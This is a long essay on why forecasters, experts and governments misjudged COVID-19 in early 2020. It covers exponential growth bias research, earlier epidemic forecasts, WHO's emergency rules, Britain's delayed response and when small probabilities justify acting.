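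The same commenter noticed that the death rate among confirmed cases was 3.1% in Hubei but averaged only 0.1% in ten other provinces, and suggested that the virus was mutating into milder forms. A simpler explanation is that Hubei's hospitals were overwhelmed, mild cases there were missed, and infections elsewhere were more recent.

Simple estimates of deaths were also too high. One reader multiplied a few probabilities and got a 1 in 300 chance that a randomly chosen person would die of the virus, then revised it to 1 in 67, or about 116 million deaths. Another reader bet £500 against £50 that the revised figure was at least ten times too high, and was right.

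The inside view was therefore good for predicting whether the virus would spread but poor for predicting how many people it would kill. The virus's properties could not determine contact rates over the following year, because those depended on decisions nobody had yet made.

The amateur forecaster who had relied on past fizzles later concluded that any prediction should use at least two models. An inside-view estimate, made with what was known at the time, would have raised the forecast to about 30%. A commenter replied that this would have been too high at the start of January and too low by the end. A second model also helps only if it is reasonably good, because averaging in a much worse one makes the forecast worse.

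### Manheim's postmortem

In 2020, David Manheim, a researcher who had written about influenza pandemics in his dissertation, published an unusually open postmortem of his own errors. He wrote that he had been slow to move from the base rate and had underestimated the severity of COVID-19 for too long. He recalled saying in January that people should be very concerned, but a reader who followed his link found a message mostly about why early estimates of death rates are too high and why officials shouldn't cry wolf. He did not clearly say that the United States should expect large numbers of deaths until early March.

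Manheim also blamed his trust in other people's forecasts. He had assumed that Good Judgment's combined estimate was better than any individual's, which he still thought was usually true. He had also followed the prevailing sentiment among infectious disease experts. If those forecasters and experts were relying on the same base rate as he was, their agreement gave him little new evidence.

He was unsure how to avoid repeating the mistake, because staying with the base rate is right most of the time and following every outbreak closely takes too much effort. A reader answered that somebody has to do that work. A forecaster can follow outbreaks closely, accept the base rate, or find someone else who is following them. The last option takes the least effort, but because such events are rare, people get few chances to learn whose judgement is good.

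Another reader suggested changing how forecasters keep score. The superforecasters' 3% forecast got a Brier score of 0.94, where higher is worse, and a forecast of 0.1% would have done only slightly worse, at 0.998. A logarithmic score, which takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would be 3.5 for the first forecast and 6.9 for the second, again with higher being worse. That would give forecasters a stronger reason not to round a small risk down to zero.

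### When the alarms were wrong

Sceptics in January 2020 had good reasons to distrust frightening numbers. *Forecasting efforts from prior epidemics and COVID-19 predictions* (Nadella, Swaminathan and Subramanian, 2020) compares earlier forecasts with what happened. Prominent experts had forecast up to 200 million deaths from H5N1 bird flu, which had killed 455 people by 2020, and 50,000 from the human form of mad cow disease, which had killed 177 by 2015. Canada was forecast to have 4,432 SARS cases by June 2003 but had 188.

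There were many more forecasts of the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Of 35 predictions, 25 were too high and 10 too low, and the worst overestimated deaths in Liberia by 9,495%. Nadella and colleagues had to convert most of the case forecasts into deaths, and they assumed a 50% fatality rate where a study gave none. About 40% of reported cases died, so the conversion made some forecasts look slightly worse, but it can't explain an error of nearly a hundredfold.

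In the best-known Ebola projection, the CDC estimated that there could be more than a million cases by January 2015. The epidemic ended with about 28,600. The projection assumed that nobody would expand treatment or change their behaviour, but people did both. Scott Alexander suggested on Slate Star Codex that people who warned about Ebola, such as the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, may have helped to contain the epidemic. That is plausible, but the same argument could excuse any overestimate. The H5N1 forecast was also conditional, describing what a pandemic could do if the virus began to spread easily between people, which it never did.

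A forecaster who remembered these episodes was right to discount extreme death tolls, but Nadella and colleagues also found forecasts that were far too low. Two forecasts of American swine flu cases by June 2009 predicted 2,000 to 2,500, when the actual number was about 100,000. In 2020, a worst-case forecast for Italy predicted 50,562 cases by 31 May, when the country had over 230,000. Their review supports wide ranges more than low estimates.

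Most alarms since 2020, like most earlier ones, have not led to a severe pandemic. WHO declared a PHEIC over mpox, a relative of smallpox, in July 2022. When it ended the emergency in May 2023, 111 countries had reported about 87,000 cases and 140 deaths. It declared another in August 2024, as a different strain spread in central Africa, and ended it in September 2025. Of the eight PHEICs that WHO declared between 2009 and 2025, only the one for COVID-19 concerned a severe pandemic. That rate, 12.5%, is close to the starting probabilities a forecaster could have worked out in 2019.

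Mpox reached far more countries than the new coronavirus had by the end of January 2020, so the number of countries was a poor guide on its own to how dangerous an outbreak would become. Mpox spread mainly through close physical contact, often during sex, and vaccines already existed. H5N1 has spread widely among birds since 2022 and reached American dairy cattle in 2024. By early 2025 the United States had confirmed 70 human infections, mostly in people who worked with cattle or poultry, and had found no spread between people. The lack of known spread between people matters more than the number of infected animals, because a virus that doesn't pass between people can't cause a pandemic until it changes.

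## Why compounding growth is underestimated

A forecaster who had corrected the case counts and chosen a sensible base rate still had to project the growth forward, and most people do that badly. They underestimate how fast a compounding quantity grows, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman defined it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", and *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a research review, uses their definition. Linearizing means adding roughly the same amount at each step when the real process multiplies.

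### What people do with a growing series

Wagenaar and Sagaria published the classic experiments in 1975. They asked people to continue exponential series by intuition, without calculating. Two years later Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summed up the results in a formula for the typical answer:

answer = last number shown × (α × e^(βr))^k

Here r is the true growth rate per step and k is the number of steps ahead. β (beta) is the share of the growth rate that a person takes into account, and α (alpha) is a general willingness to name large numbers. Both equal 1 for someone who extrapolates perfectly. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw a list of numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph, while α was 1 or a little more.

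Suppose a series runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, with one number for each year from 1971 to 1975. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the value for 1980 is 22,026. A person with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 would estimate about 400, and a person working from a graph would estimate about 180. Even adding the last increase, 93, five more times would give 613.

Timmers and Wagenaar also looked for ways of presenting growth that would help people estimate it. They gave 35 students at Utrecht shrinking series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which should reach 3 by 1980. Such series are realistic, since a rising population can also be shown as a falling amount of land per person. The median student now took 54% to 65% of the growth rate into account, and the best quarter of the students were about right. The task is easier because most of the change has already happened in the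 numbers shown, and the answer has to lie between the last number and zero.

People also underestimated change less when a graph showed a falling curve. Timmers and Wagenaar drew pairs of curves, one rising and one falling, that would reach the edge of the chart at the same time. The 27 students who each judged 72 pairs said the falling curve would get there first 67% of the time.

Seeing more data points can make people underestimate exponential growth even more. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 students at Leiden the same growth, from 3 to 148, as three, five or seven numbers, and asked them to continue it. The correct answer was about 8,100, but the lines the researchers fitted to the students' answers imply typical guesses of about 780 from three numbers, 440 from five and 320 from seven. Wagenaar and Timmers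 thought that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when more numbers cover the same growth. If so, daily case counts convey an epidemic's speed poorly, and weekly counts might work better.

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people on scatterplots and found that they extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. So people's trouble with exponential growth comes from its curvature, not from an inability to read charts.

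The bias also matters outside the laboratory. In 2009 Stango and Zinman measured it in American households by how much people underestimated a loan's interest rate when they knew the repayments. The more biased households borrowed more and saved less. The economists controlled for many other differences between households, but not all, so this is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be.

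People who make this mistake tend not to know it. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) found that participants overestimated their ability to answer questions about compounding, both on their own and with a spreadsheet. People who are overconfident in this way see no reason to ask for help.

### Tests during the epidemic

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020. In one study, participants guessed the number of cases in the United States on each of the past five days, from 17 to 21 March. Their average guesses rose in almost a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives understated it more than liberals did.

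This result is less clear than it looks, because participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They were recalling the news, not extrapolating, so someone who understood compounding but had paid little attention to the early counts would make the same error. The political difference may also come from what people had heard, as Lammers and colleagues suggest when they mention President Trump's reassurances.

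The other two studies tried to correct the bias. In one, half of the participants first read that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upwards more than the other participants' guesses did, and they supported social distancing more.

In the last study, all participants learned the current count and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the count 15 days ahead. Half of them first estimated the count after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days. Their final estimates were about 2.7 times those of the others, and they too were more supportive of distancing.

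Guessing year by year did not help in the older research, and a distinction from Wagenaar and Timmers explains the difference. To extrapolate a series, a person has to notice the rule behind it and then apply that rule. In the 1970s, participants had to find the growth rate themselves, and they consistently applied the wrong one, whether in small steps or one large one. Lammers and colleagues told participants the doubling time, so they only had to apply it, and steps of exactly one doubling made that easy.

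The evidence that the instructions increased support for distancing is weaker than the evidence that they improved estimates. Lammers and colleagues report the differences in support only as P values, 0.019 and 0.024. If the instructions had no effect, differences at least as large would appear about 2% of the time, but the P values don't show how large the differences were. Participants who read that many people get this wrong may also have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for. The finding supports teaching people about doubling, but it doesn't show that ignorance of doubling was the main reason people opposed distancing.

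### Days instead of cases

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports an experiment run on 25 and 26 March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools and most of its shops. It asked 459 Swiss university students about a hypothetical epidemic in a country with 974 cases. Cases were growing by 26% a day, or doubling every three days. Measures such as hand-washing and distancing would cut the growth to 9% a day, or doubling every eight days. None of the students were in science or technology subjects, and they answered without calculators.

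Schonger and Sele randomly varied whether they described the growth as a daily percentage or a doubling time, and whether they asked how many cases there would be after 30 days or how long the country would take to reach one million.

| Question | Correct answer | Median, told daily growth | Median, told doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, no measures | 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
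| Cases after 30 days, with measures | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases the measures avoid | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days to 1 million, no measures | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Days to 1 million, with measures | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Days the measures gain | 50 | 60 | 50 |

The 15,000 in the first row is much closer to what simple addition gives than to the correct answer. Adding 26% of 974 every day for 30 days gives about 8,600 cases. Telling students the doubling time raised the median to 256,000, still only a quarter of the correct answer. Of those students, 67% guessed too low, compared with 90% of those given the daily percentage.

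Asking about time removed most of the bias. One reason is that students learned from the question that the epidemic would reach a million cases, which the other students had failed to imagine. The answer also lies in a narrow range, as it does in a shrinking series. And 30 days is a natural guess for someone who has no idea, but lucky guesses can't explain why the medians were also close for 80 days and 50 days.

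The bias led the students to underestimate the effect of the measures even more than the spread of the virus. A student who thought that the measures would prevent 8,600 cases in a month had little reason to accept school closures. Schonger and Sele found that even students who knew about the bias drastically underestimated the growth.

The scale of a chart also affects how well people estimate growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) found that people underestimated growth most when the chart had a linear scale and showed a later stage of the epidemic. Their estimates were much more accurate on a logarithmic scale, and about right when the growth rate was near 31%.

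### Why 190,000 was too low

Eurasia Group published the superforecasters' reasoning on 13 March, when they still expected a WHO total below 200,000 cases a week later. WHO had reported 125,288 cases as of 12 March, an increase of about 7,000 in one day, compared with about 5,000 the day before. At this rate, Eurasia Group wrote, the total would reach around 190,000 by 20 March. It added that wider spread and more testing could easily push the total above 200,000.

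Eurasia Group did not show how it calculated its forecast. Adding 7,000 cases a day for eight days gives 181,000. Compounding the total at its latest daily growth rate of 5.9% gives 198,000. The published figure lies between the two, so it isn't clear whether the forecasters were adding or multiplying. Both results are below the actual total of 234,073.

As in February, China's flat case count in WHO's bulletins hid the growth elsewhere. Between 5 and 12 March, China's count barely moved, from 80,565 to about 81,000, while the count for the rest of the world tripled, from 14,768 to about 44,300. That is growth of 17% a day, or a doubling every 4.4 days. Eight more days at that rate would bring the count outside China to about 155,500. Adding China's 81,000 would make the total about 236,000.

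| Method | Forecast for 20 March |
|---|---|
| Add 7,000 cases a day | 181,000 |
| Eurasia Group's published figure | 190,000 |
| Compound the worldwide total at 5.9% a day | 198,000 |
| Hold China flat, triple the rest every week | 236,000 |
| Hold China flat, double the rest every 3.8 days | 272,000 |
| WHO's count on the day | 234,073 |

Compounding the total fails because its growth rate doesn't stay the same. When one part is flat,

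growth rate of the total = growing part's share of the total × growing part's own growth rate

On 12 March, countries outside China had 35% of the world's cases. Their count was growing by 17% a day, which added about 6% a day to the world total. If that growth continued and China's count stayed flat, those countries would have about two-thirds of all cases by 20 March, and the total would be growing by 11% a day. The total would grow faster even though neither part's growth rate had changed. A forecaster who understands compounding can still miss this by assuming that the combined number grows at a constant rate.

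The match between 236,000 and 234,073 is partly luck. With the 3.8-day doubling time of the two weeks to 11 March, the same method gives 272,000, which is 16% too high. But both estimates are well above 200,000. The total would have stayed below that only if the doubling time outside China had lengthened almost immediately from 4.4 days to more than 5.6 days.

The total for the rest of the world also combined countries growing at different rates. Between 9 and 15 March, reported cases rose from 213 to 1,678 in the United States, from 1,116 to 4,469 in France and from 7,375 to 21,157 in Italy, which are doubling times of about 2, 3 and 4 days. Forecasting each country separately would have made a large difference over a longer period, because the United States had the fewest cases of the three and the fastest growth. But small counts are noisier. Much of the American growth that week came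 from testing people who would previously have gone uncounted, and projecting a two-day doubling time for a month would have given an absurd answer.

### Why 47 million was too high

The effective altruist post of late January contained exactly this kind of projection. Its author fitted an exponential curve to China's case counts:

cases = 38.7 × e^(0.389 × (t + 11))

where t is the number of days since 26 January. The curve fits the past well. For 26 January it gives about 2,790 cases, and the reported number was 2,808. A growth rate of 0.389 means that cases double every 1.8 days. Twenty-five days later, on 20 February, the curve reaches 47 million cases, but WHO had counted about 76,000. In early March it passes the population of the world.

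The author did not publish a forecast for 20 February. The post used the curve to show that growth was fast and regular, which was true at the time. But extending the curve to that date shows the danger of considering only compounding. The result was too high by a factor of more than 600, a far larger error than any of the superforecasters' underestimates.

China's lockdown of Wuhan and restrictions on contacts elsewhere explain only part of the gap. If cases had doubled every four days from 26 January, a pace closer to that of later outbreaks before people changed their behaviour, there would have been about 214,000 reported cases by 20 February, nearly three times the actual number. With a doubling time of 3.4 days, there would have been about 460,000, six times the actual number. The rest of the error came from the doubling time of 1.8 days, which was too short because it reflected the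 speed of testing as well as that of the virus.

Small errors in a growth rate also compound. When the author updated the curve with one more day of data, the growth rate rose from 0.389 to 0.401, which raised the projection for 20 February from 47 million to 66 million.

Studies that try to correct exponential growth bias can also mislead readers who take a correct calculation for a good forecast. Participants in the last study by Lammers and colleagues learned that cases were doubling every three days, which makes 32 times as many after 15 days. The United States had about 200,000 cases at the end of March, so that rate would have produced 6.4 million by mid-April. The country had confirmed roughly 600,000. A participant who underestimated the growth could easily have come closer than one who did the arithmetic correctly.

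Exponential projections are most reliable over periods no longer than the delay between infection and confirmation. In China this delay was about 13 days, so nearly everyone in the 20 March count had already caught the virus by about 7 March. New restrictions after that could not change the count much; only a change in testing could. This is why extrapolating eight days ahead worked in March but extrapolating 25 days ahead in January did not. Beyond about two weeks, a forecaster also has to predict what people and governments will do.

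### How much the bias explains

The experiments show convincingly that ordinary people underestimate compounding when they rely on intuition. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the bias persisted even when participants were paid for correct answers, and also appeared in people with more mathematical training.

Some of the underestimation may be reasonable, because most exponential growth in real life eventually slows, and people who have learned this from experience will give lower answers than the formula. That would explain why people project rising trends too low, but the researchers tried to rule it out. Wagenaar and Timmers asked for the value if the process went on uninhibited, and Schonger and Sele stated the growth rate for the whole period. Some participants probably ignored these conditions, but it is hard to believe that 90% of the Swiss students who were given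 the daily percentage did. Most of the bias therefore looks like a real mistake.

Exponential growth bias matters most in public opinion. In April 2020, the British public underestimated infections 25-fold, the kind of error this bias produces. But people may also have expected the lockdown to end the epidemic, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

The bias doesn't explain the modellers well, because they work with exponential growth professionally and based their January warnings on it. Many amateur forecasters also expected fast growth. By 10 February, Metaculus users had put most of their probability above the maximum of the original scale.

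Even the American experts who badly underestimated the count for 29 March accounted for compounding. If they started from the count of 1,678 on 15 March, their average forecast of about 20,000 implied that cases would double every four days. That was a reasonable pace for infections, but the reported count grew much faster as testing expanded.

Officials and doctors who were calm in February had a different reason. Schaffner, for example, was counting on containment. If it had worked, each case would have infected fewer than one other person on average, and cases would not have grown exponentially. He misjudged how well the virus could be contained, not how quickly exponential growth adds up. The superforecasters who gave 3% in February may have made the same mistake, since someone who expected contact tracing to work could reasonably doubt that cases outside China would keep doubling fast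 enough to pass 200,000.

By 13 March, faith in containment could no longer justify a forecast of 190,000, because most of the infections that would decide the answer a week later had already happened. Of all the professional forecasts, this one is the most likely to show exponential growth bias, although compounding the combined total would have produced nearly the same number.

People who commission a forecast can find out which error is likely by asking what doubling time it assumes and what the forecaster expects to lengthen it. If the answer is "five days, until contact tracing slows the spread", they can check it against the next week's cases. A forecaster who has no doubling time in mind is probably assuming that cases will rise by the same number each week.

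## Why warnings did not become action

By mid-February 2020, the British government was planning for a worst case in which up to 80% of the population caught the virus. Its chief medical officer had put the chance of this at 10%. The prime minister first chaired an emergency meeting about the outbreak on 2 March. Many other governments were as slow. Their officials had heard the warnings, but their rules and habits required more proof than anyone could supply in time.

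### WHO's alarm

WHO declares emergencies under the International Health Regulations, which bind its member states. Each state must report any outbreak that could become a PHEIC, and an outbreak qualifies if it meets at least two of four conditions:

- it has a serious impact on public health
- it is unusual or unexpected
- it carries a significant risk of spreading between countries
- it carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade

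By 22 January, when WHO's committee of experts first met, the outbreak was clearly unusual, and travellers had carried the virus to Thailand and Japan. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response thought that by then the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a public health emergency of international concern.

However, WHO doesn't have to declare an emergency when the conditions are met. The affected country first presents its views to the committee. In this case the committee split, and Tedros declared the emergency a week later, after visiting China. That week probably made little difference, because most governments did not respond to the declaration when it came.

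The panel also criticised WHO's standard of proof earlier in January. WHO's practice was to base its advice on the balance of existing evidence. It told countries that the virus might be spreading between people and recommended precautions for health workers, but it did not tell countries to assume that it was. The panel argued that WHO should assume sustained spread between people for any new respiratory pathogen unless the evidence specifically indicates otherwise.

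In mid-January few people had looked hard for human-to-human spread, so the lack of clear evidence for it meant little. Judged on the balance of evidence, that lack still seemed reassuring, but under the panel's rule it would have counted for nothing until someone had looked properly. The panel's rule would also produce more false alarms, which may be why it covers only new respiratory pathogens.

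The Regulations encouraged caution. SARS led member states to finish revising them in 2005, and the new version set requirements that WHO had to meet before its Director-General could act. It also prohibited unnecessary interference with travel and trade. The panel found that the rules emphasized what countries should not do more than what they should do. On 30 January, the committee recommended no travel restrictions.

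The committee said that day that it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries found cases early, isolated them, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. Only a minority of countries began a comprehensive response. The panel noted an apparent lack of understanding that a PHEIC was the highest alert WHO could issue. Instead, people increasingly pressed WHO to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word that then had no legal force. By the time Tedros did so on 11 March, 41 days after the PHEIC declaration, cases outside China had grown roughly 380-fold. Since September 2025, amended Regulations have allowed the Director-General to declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above the PHEIC.

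### Why waiting looked cheap

The panel found that governments that did not know how bad the virus would be saw waiting as the less damaging choice. This is understandable, because a minister who closes schools or cancels events causes immediate, visible harm and gets the blame if nothing happens. The harm from waiting appears weeks later, and nobody can say exactly how much of it the minister caused.

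Waiting did harm even when governments only needed to buy supplies. In early February Tedros warned of delays of four to six months in the supply of face masks and protective suits. A government that ordered masks that week might not have received them until June. By March, factories could make about 40% less than the world needed, and by April 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies.

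Some governments also thought they were ready. Countries rated their own preparedness at an average of 64 out of 100, and the United States ranked first in an independent academic index. The panel found that none of these measures predicted how well countries did against COVID-19. The measures gave too little weight to political leadership, trust in government and the ability to respond quickly.

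### Britain's February

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, published on 20 November 2025, examines political decisions during the pandemic. In it, Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the Inquiry, sums up the response of the UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments as "too little, too late". She calls February 2020 "a lost month", the phrase the Independent Panel had used four years earlier.

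The British government's emergency bodies began meeting early. SAGE, the scientists who advise the government in emergencies, first met about the virus on 22 January. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Minutes of the COBR Novel Coronavirus (M)(1) meeting* show that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired a meeting of COBR, the government's emergency committee, two days later. But the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair COBR until 2 March, and neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the mid-February school holiday, according to the BMA, the British doctors' union.

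Johnson's absence probably wasn't the only problem. Simon Stevens, who ran the National Health Service in England at the time, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that COBR meetings were so large that substantial discussion was hard, and that some departments sent more senior ministers than others. According to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, the Inquiry also found COBR poorly suited to a crisis as long as a pandemic.

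SAGE offered a consensus view based on the evidence available at the time, and only on scientific questions, according to Hallett's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), the report's second volume. Like WHO's similar standard, this approach is weak when evidence arrives late. The government also never gave SAGE clear objectives. Scientists can't recommend a policy unless they know whether ministers want to stop an epidemic, slow it, or keep hospitals from overflowing.

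### A plan for influenza

British planners had prepared mainly for an influenza pandemic. Influenza spreads so quickly that contact tracing does little to stop it, so the plan aimed to slow the disease and cope with the sick. It relied little on mass testing or tracing, the main tools of containment. *COVID*, an article about Britain's preparedness, describes how, in early February, officials applied the lessons of influenza exercises to the new virus. In their worst case, up to 80% of people would be infected and half of those would have symptoms.

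It was reasonable to expect another influenza pandemic, since influenza had caused every severe respiratory pandemic of the previous century. But a response designed for influenza would not necessarily suit a different disease. The coronavirus spread more slowly between people than influenza, which gave contact tracers more time, but Britain abandoned community testing in the spring of 2020 just as infections were taking off, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, told the Inquiry that Britain might have avoided its first lockdown if it had learned from other countries.

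Officials had not finished preparing for influenza either. A 2016 exercise called Cygnus revealed large gaps and led to 22 recommendations. By June 2020, officials had carried out eight of them.

Ministers did not know this, or did not take it in. Hallett found that the governments relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was properly prepared. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* attributes the assurances to the Department of Health and Social Care, and says that limited testing left ministers unaware of how far the virus was spreading.

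By 12 March, the attempt to contain the virus had failed. Scientific advisers had not recommended a change of policy because they, too, did not know how widely it had spread. According to the BBC's report on the Inquiry's findings, Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment and thought it best to wait for WHO. Meanwhile, WHO had just called the outbreak a pandemic, partly because it was alarmed by how little governments were doing.

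On 13 March it became clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance and isolate, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. Hallett rejected the view that the lockdown was a mistake, and wrote that the governments "had no choice by then" because of what they had done and failed to do earlier.

### Places that moved early

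A few places acted in January on the same public information. Taiwan's officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December, the day they wrote to WHO about the outbreak. By the end of 2020, South Korea had recorded fewer than 1,000 deaths from COVID-19, and Taiwan, Singapore and Viet Nam fewer than 40 each. Britain, which has a smaller population than Viet Nam, had recorded 75,346.

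The panel studied 28 countries, including some with the best and worst results. It counted China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Viet Nam among those that tried to contain the virus aggressively. Such countries found and isolated cases quickly, traced contacts, provided places to isolate and supported people who had to stay home. The panel found that relying on a single measure, such as compulsory masks or school closures, did not work.

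After SARS, governments in East and Southeast Asia set up clear chains of command for the next outbreak and moved health protection into new central agencies. In 2015, MERS infected 185 people in South Korea, killed 38, and cost the country $2.6 billion in lost tourism and $1 billion in response costs. South Korea then gave its regulators a way to approve new tests quickly in an emergency, whereas in the United States the 2020 emergency declaration made it harder for hospitals to use their own tests.

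People drew opposite lessons from SARS. Forecasters in countries it had barely touched saw it as one more scare that had faded, while officials in Singapore or Taiwan saw it as a disaster they had stopped only by acting fast.

Experience with earlier outbreaks does not fully explain which countries contained COVID-19. Canada had one of the worst SARS outbreaks outside Asia but did not contain COVID-19, while New Zealand contained it despite having almost no experience of SARS. Islands and countries with few land crossings can also control their borders more easily. And because the panel chose its countries partly by their results, it may have credited some successes to features that had little to do with them.

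Still, these places show that delay was avoidable. There is no evidence that their governments had better forecasts than Britain's. According to the panel, they took precautions to gain time while they learned from other countries, especially Wuhan, where the lockdown showed that strict measures could stop the outbreak.

### When a small probability justifies action

Acting before the evidence is complete does not mean acting on every fear. The standard rule is to act when

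p × A > C

where p is the probability that the threat is real, A is the loss that acting would avoid if it is, and C is the cost of acting. Dividing both sides by A gives the lowest probability that justifies the measure, C/A.

Suppose a health minister can spend one unit on masks and test kits that would save 50 units in a pandemic. The minister should buy them if the chance of a pandemic is above 1/50, or 2%. A lockdown that costs 20 units and would also save 50 makes sense only above 40%. A minister who puts the chance at 10% should therefore buy the masks but not impose the lockdown. Similarly, a warning too weak to justify closing schools may still justify hiring contact tracers.

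A is the avoidable loss, which is usually much smaller than the whole loss. If a measure has an 80% chance of working, A shrinks by a fifth. If other countries carry on as before, one country's action may prevent little loss outside its borders.

The rule also applies to preparation before any outbreak. In 2016 an international commission proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparedness, and put the potential cost of pandemics over the century at more than $6 trillion. The extra spending would total $450 billion over a century, so it would pay for itself if it prevented 7.5% of that loss. Governments could see that this was a good investment without forecasting any particular pandemic. Yet 16 reports by high-level panels and commissions had recommended better preparation since 2009, and governments had never carried out most of their recommendations.

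### The price of a week

The rule above compares acting with never acting, but governments in February were choosing between acting now and acting later. While an epidemic grows unchecked, a delay of w days multiplies the number of infections by 2^(w/D), where D is the doubling time:

| Doubling time | One week late | Two weeks late | Four weeks late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 times | 25 times | 645 times |
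| 4 days | 3.4 times | 11 times | 128 times |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 7 times | 49 times |

Delay also makes the eventual restrictions last longer, so a government that puts off a lockdown to spare the economy can end up with a much longer one. If infections double every D days before a lockdown and halve every H days during it, a government that starts w days late needs an extra w × H / D days of lockdown to bring infections down to the same level. If infections double every three days and then halve every 14, a week's delay adds about 33 days.

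Waiting can still be right when the threat may not be real. Suppose that a government can impose a 30-day lockdown now, or wait a week and know for certain whether it is needed. If the threat is real, waiting costs 33 extra days. If it isn't, waiting saves 30. Counting only days of restriction, waiting is better when

(1 − p) × 30 > p × 33

which is true when p is below about 48%. Counting deaths as well would lower that figure, perhaps by a lot. But at 10%, in January, a minister could reasonably have refused a national lockdown.

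Waiting a week rarely settled the question in 2020, although the calculation assumes that it does. It brought little new information because confirmed cases in China reflected infections about 13 days old and most countries were hardly testing. By mid-March, there was no longer any doubt that the epidemic was real.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The best-known estimate of how many deaths delay caused is for Britain's last week before lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) estimates that locking down on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by about 23,000, or 48% of deaths in the first wave.

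The estimate comes from modelling by Ferguson's team at Imperial. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two professors who have examined the estimate, say the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). They are right that nobody can observe what an earlier lockdown would have done. The Inquiry's press release and short summary also give a single figure without a range, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

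The size of the estimate is reasonable, though. If infections had been doubling every three days until the lockdown, a week's delay would have multiplied deaths by five, and locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 80% of them. A 48% reduction roughly matches infections taking a week to double. Slower growth is plausible for that week because the government had already advised people to keep apart.

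It is unclear how much of the later fall in infections the lockdown itself caused. If people had already changed their behaviour enough to turn the epidemic round, an earlier order would have saved fewer lives. Hallett left this open, writing that the lockdown might have been shorter, and conceivably unnecessary, if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner. The conclusion that earlier restrictions of some kind would have saved many thousands of lives is therefore safer than the exact number.

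The estimate covers only the first wave. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* points out that the Inquiry did not say fewer people would have died over the whole pandemic, which had killed 227,000 in Britain by 2023. Some people who escaped infection in the spring might have caught the virus the next winter, but others would have lived to get the vaccine, which Britain began giving in December 2020.

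### Was it a failure of prediction?

In a Slate Star Codex essay that cited the superforecasters' 3% alongside the stock market's record high, Scott Alexander argued that the more serious failure was in deciding what to do. He had once surveyed members of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had signed up to have their brains frozen after death in the hope that future doctors could revive them. They put the chance of success at 12%, while a comparison group with no interest in being frozen put it at 15%. The people who signed up thought a 12% chance of a very long life was worth paying for.

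Alexander argued that most people treated the virus the way the comparison group treated cryonics. They thought a disaster was unlikely, so they behaved as if it would not happen until somebody proved otherwise. He saw the same habit at the CDC, which had advised the public against masks for years because there were few good randomised trials. Doctors have sound reasons to distrust untested treatments, but here they treated "not proven to work" as "does not work". Alexander guessed that masks had an 80% chance of helping, which he thought was enough to justify such a cheap precaution.

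He asked the same of journalists, writing that if they believed there was a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic, that should have been the headline. He held up the journalist Kelsey Piper as an example because her advice was right even though her forecast was wrong. On 6 February she wrote that the outbreak probably would not become a nightmare pandemic but still could, and then urged readers to buy essential supplies.

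In April 2020, a journalist writing in UnHerd criticized an article he had published in January, which said that the virus would not be the next Black Death. That was true, but it committed him to nothing and did not tell readers to prepare. He compared the situation to Russian roulette, which nobody sensible plays even though the chance of surviving is 83%. Liptay, a superforecaster who gave wide ranges, told him that governments should prepare for the outcome that only 5% of possibilities exceed, not the middle one.

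Britain is good evidence for Alexander's view. Its government had a worst-case scenario, an estimate of its probability and a warning from its own advisers, and it still lost a month. The places that acted early also support this view.

But the forecasts also failed, and Alexander was too forgiving of them. He compared the superforecasters' 3% with two earlier misses, a 29% chance that Donald Trump would win the 2016 election and a 23% chance that Britain would vote to leave the European Union. Events with those odds happen about one time in four, but an event with a 3% chance happens about one time in 33, so the superforecasters' miss needs more explaining. They were also answering a narrow question about reported cases within a month, and a minister who read the 3% as the chance of a severe pandemic would have been badly misled.

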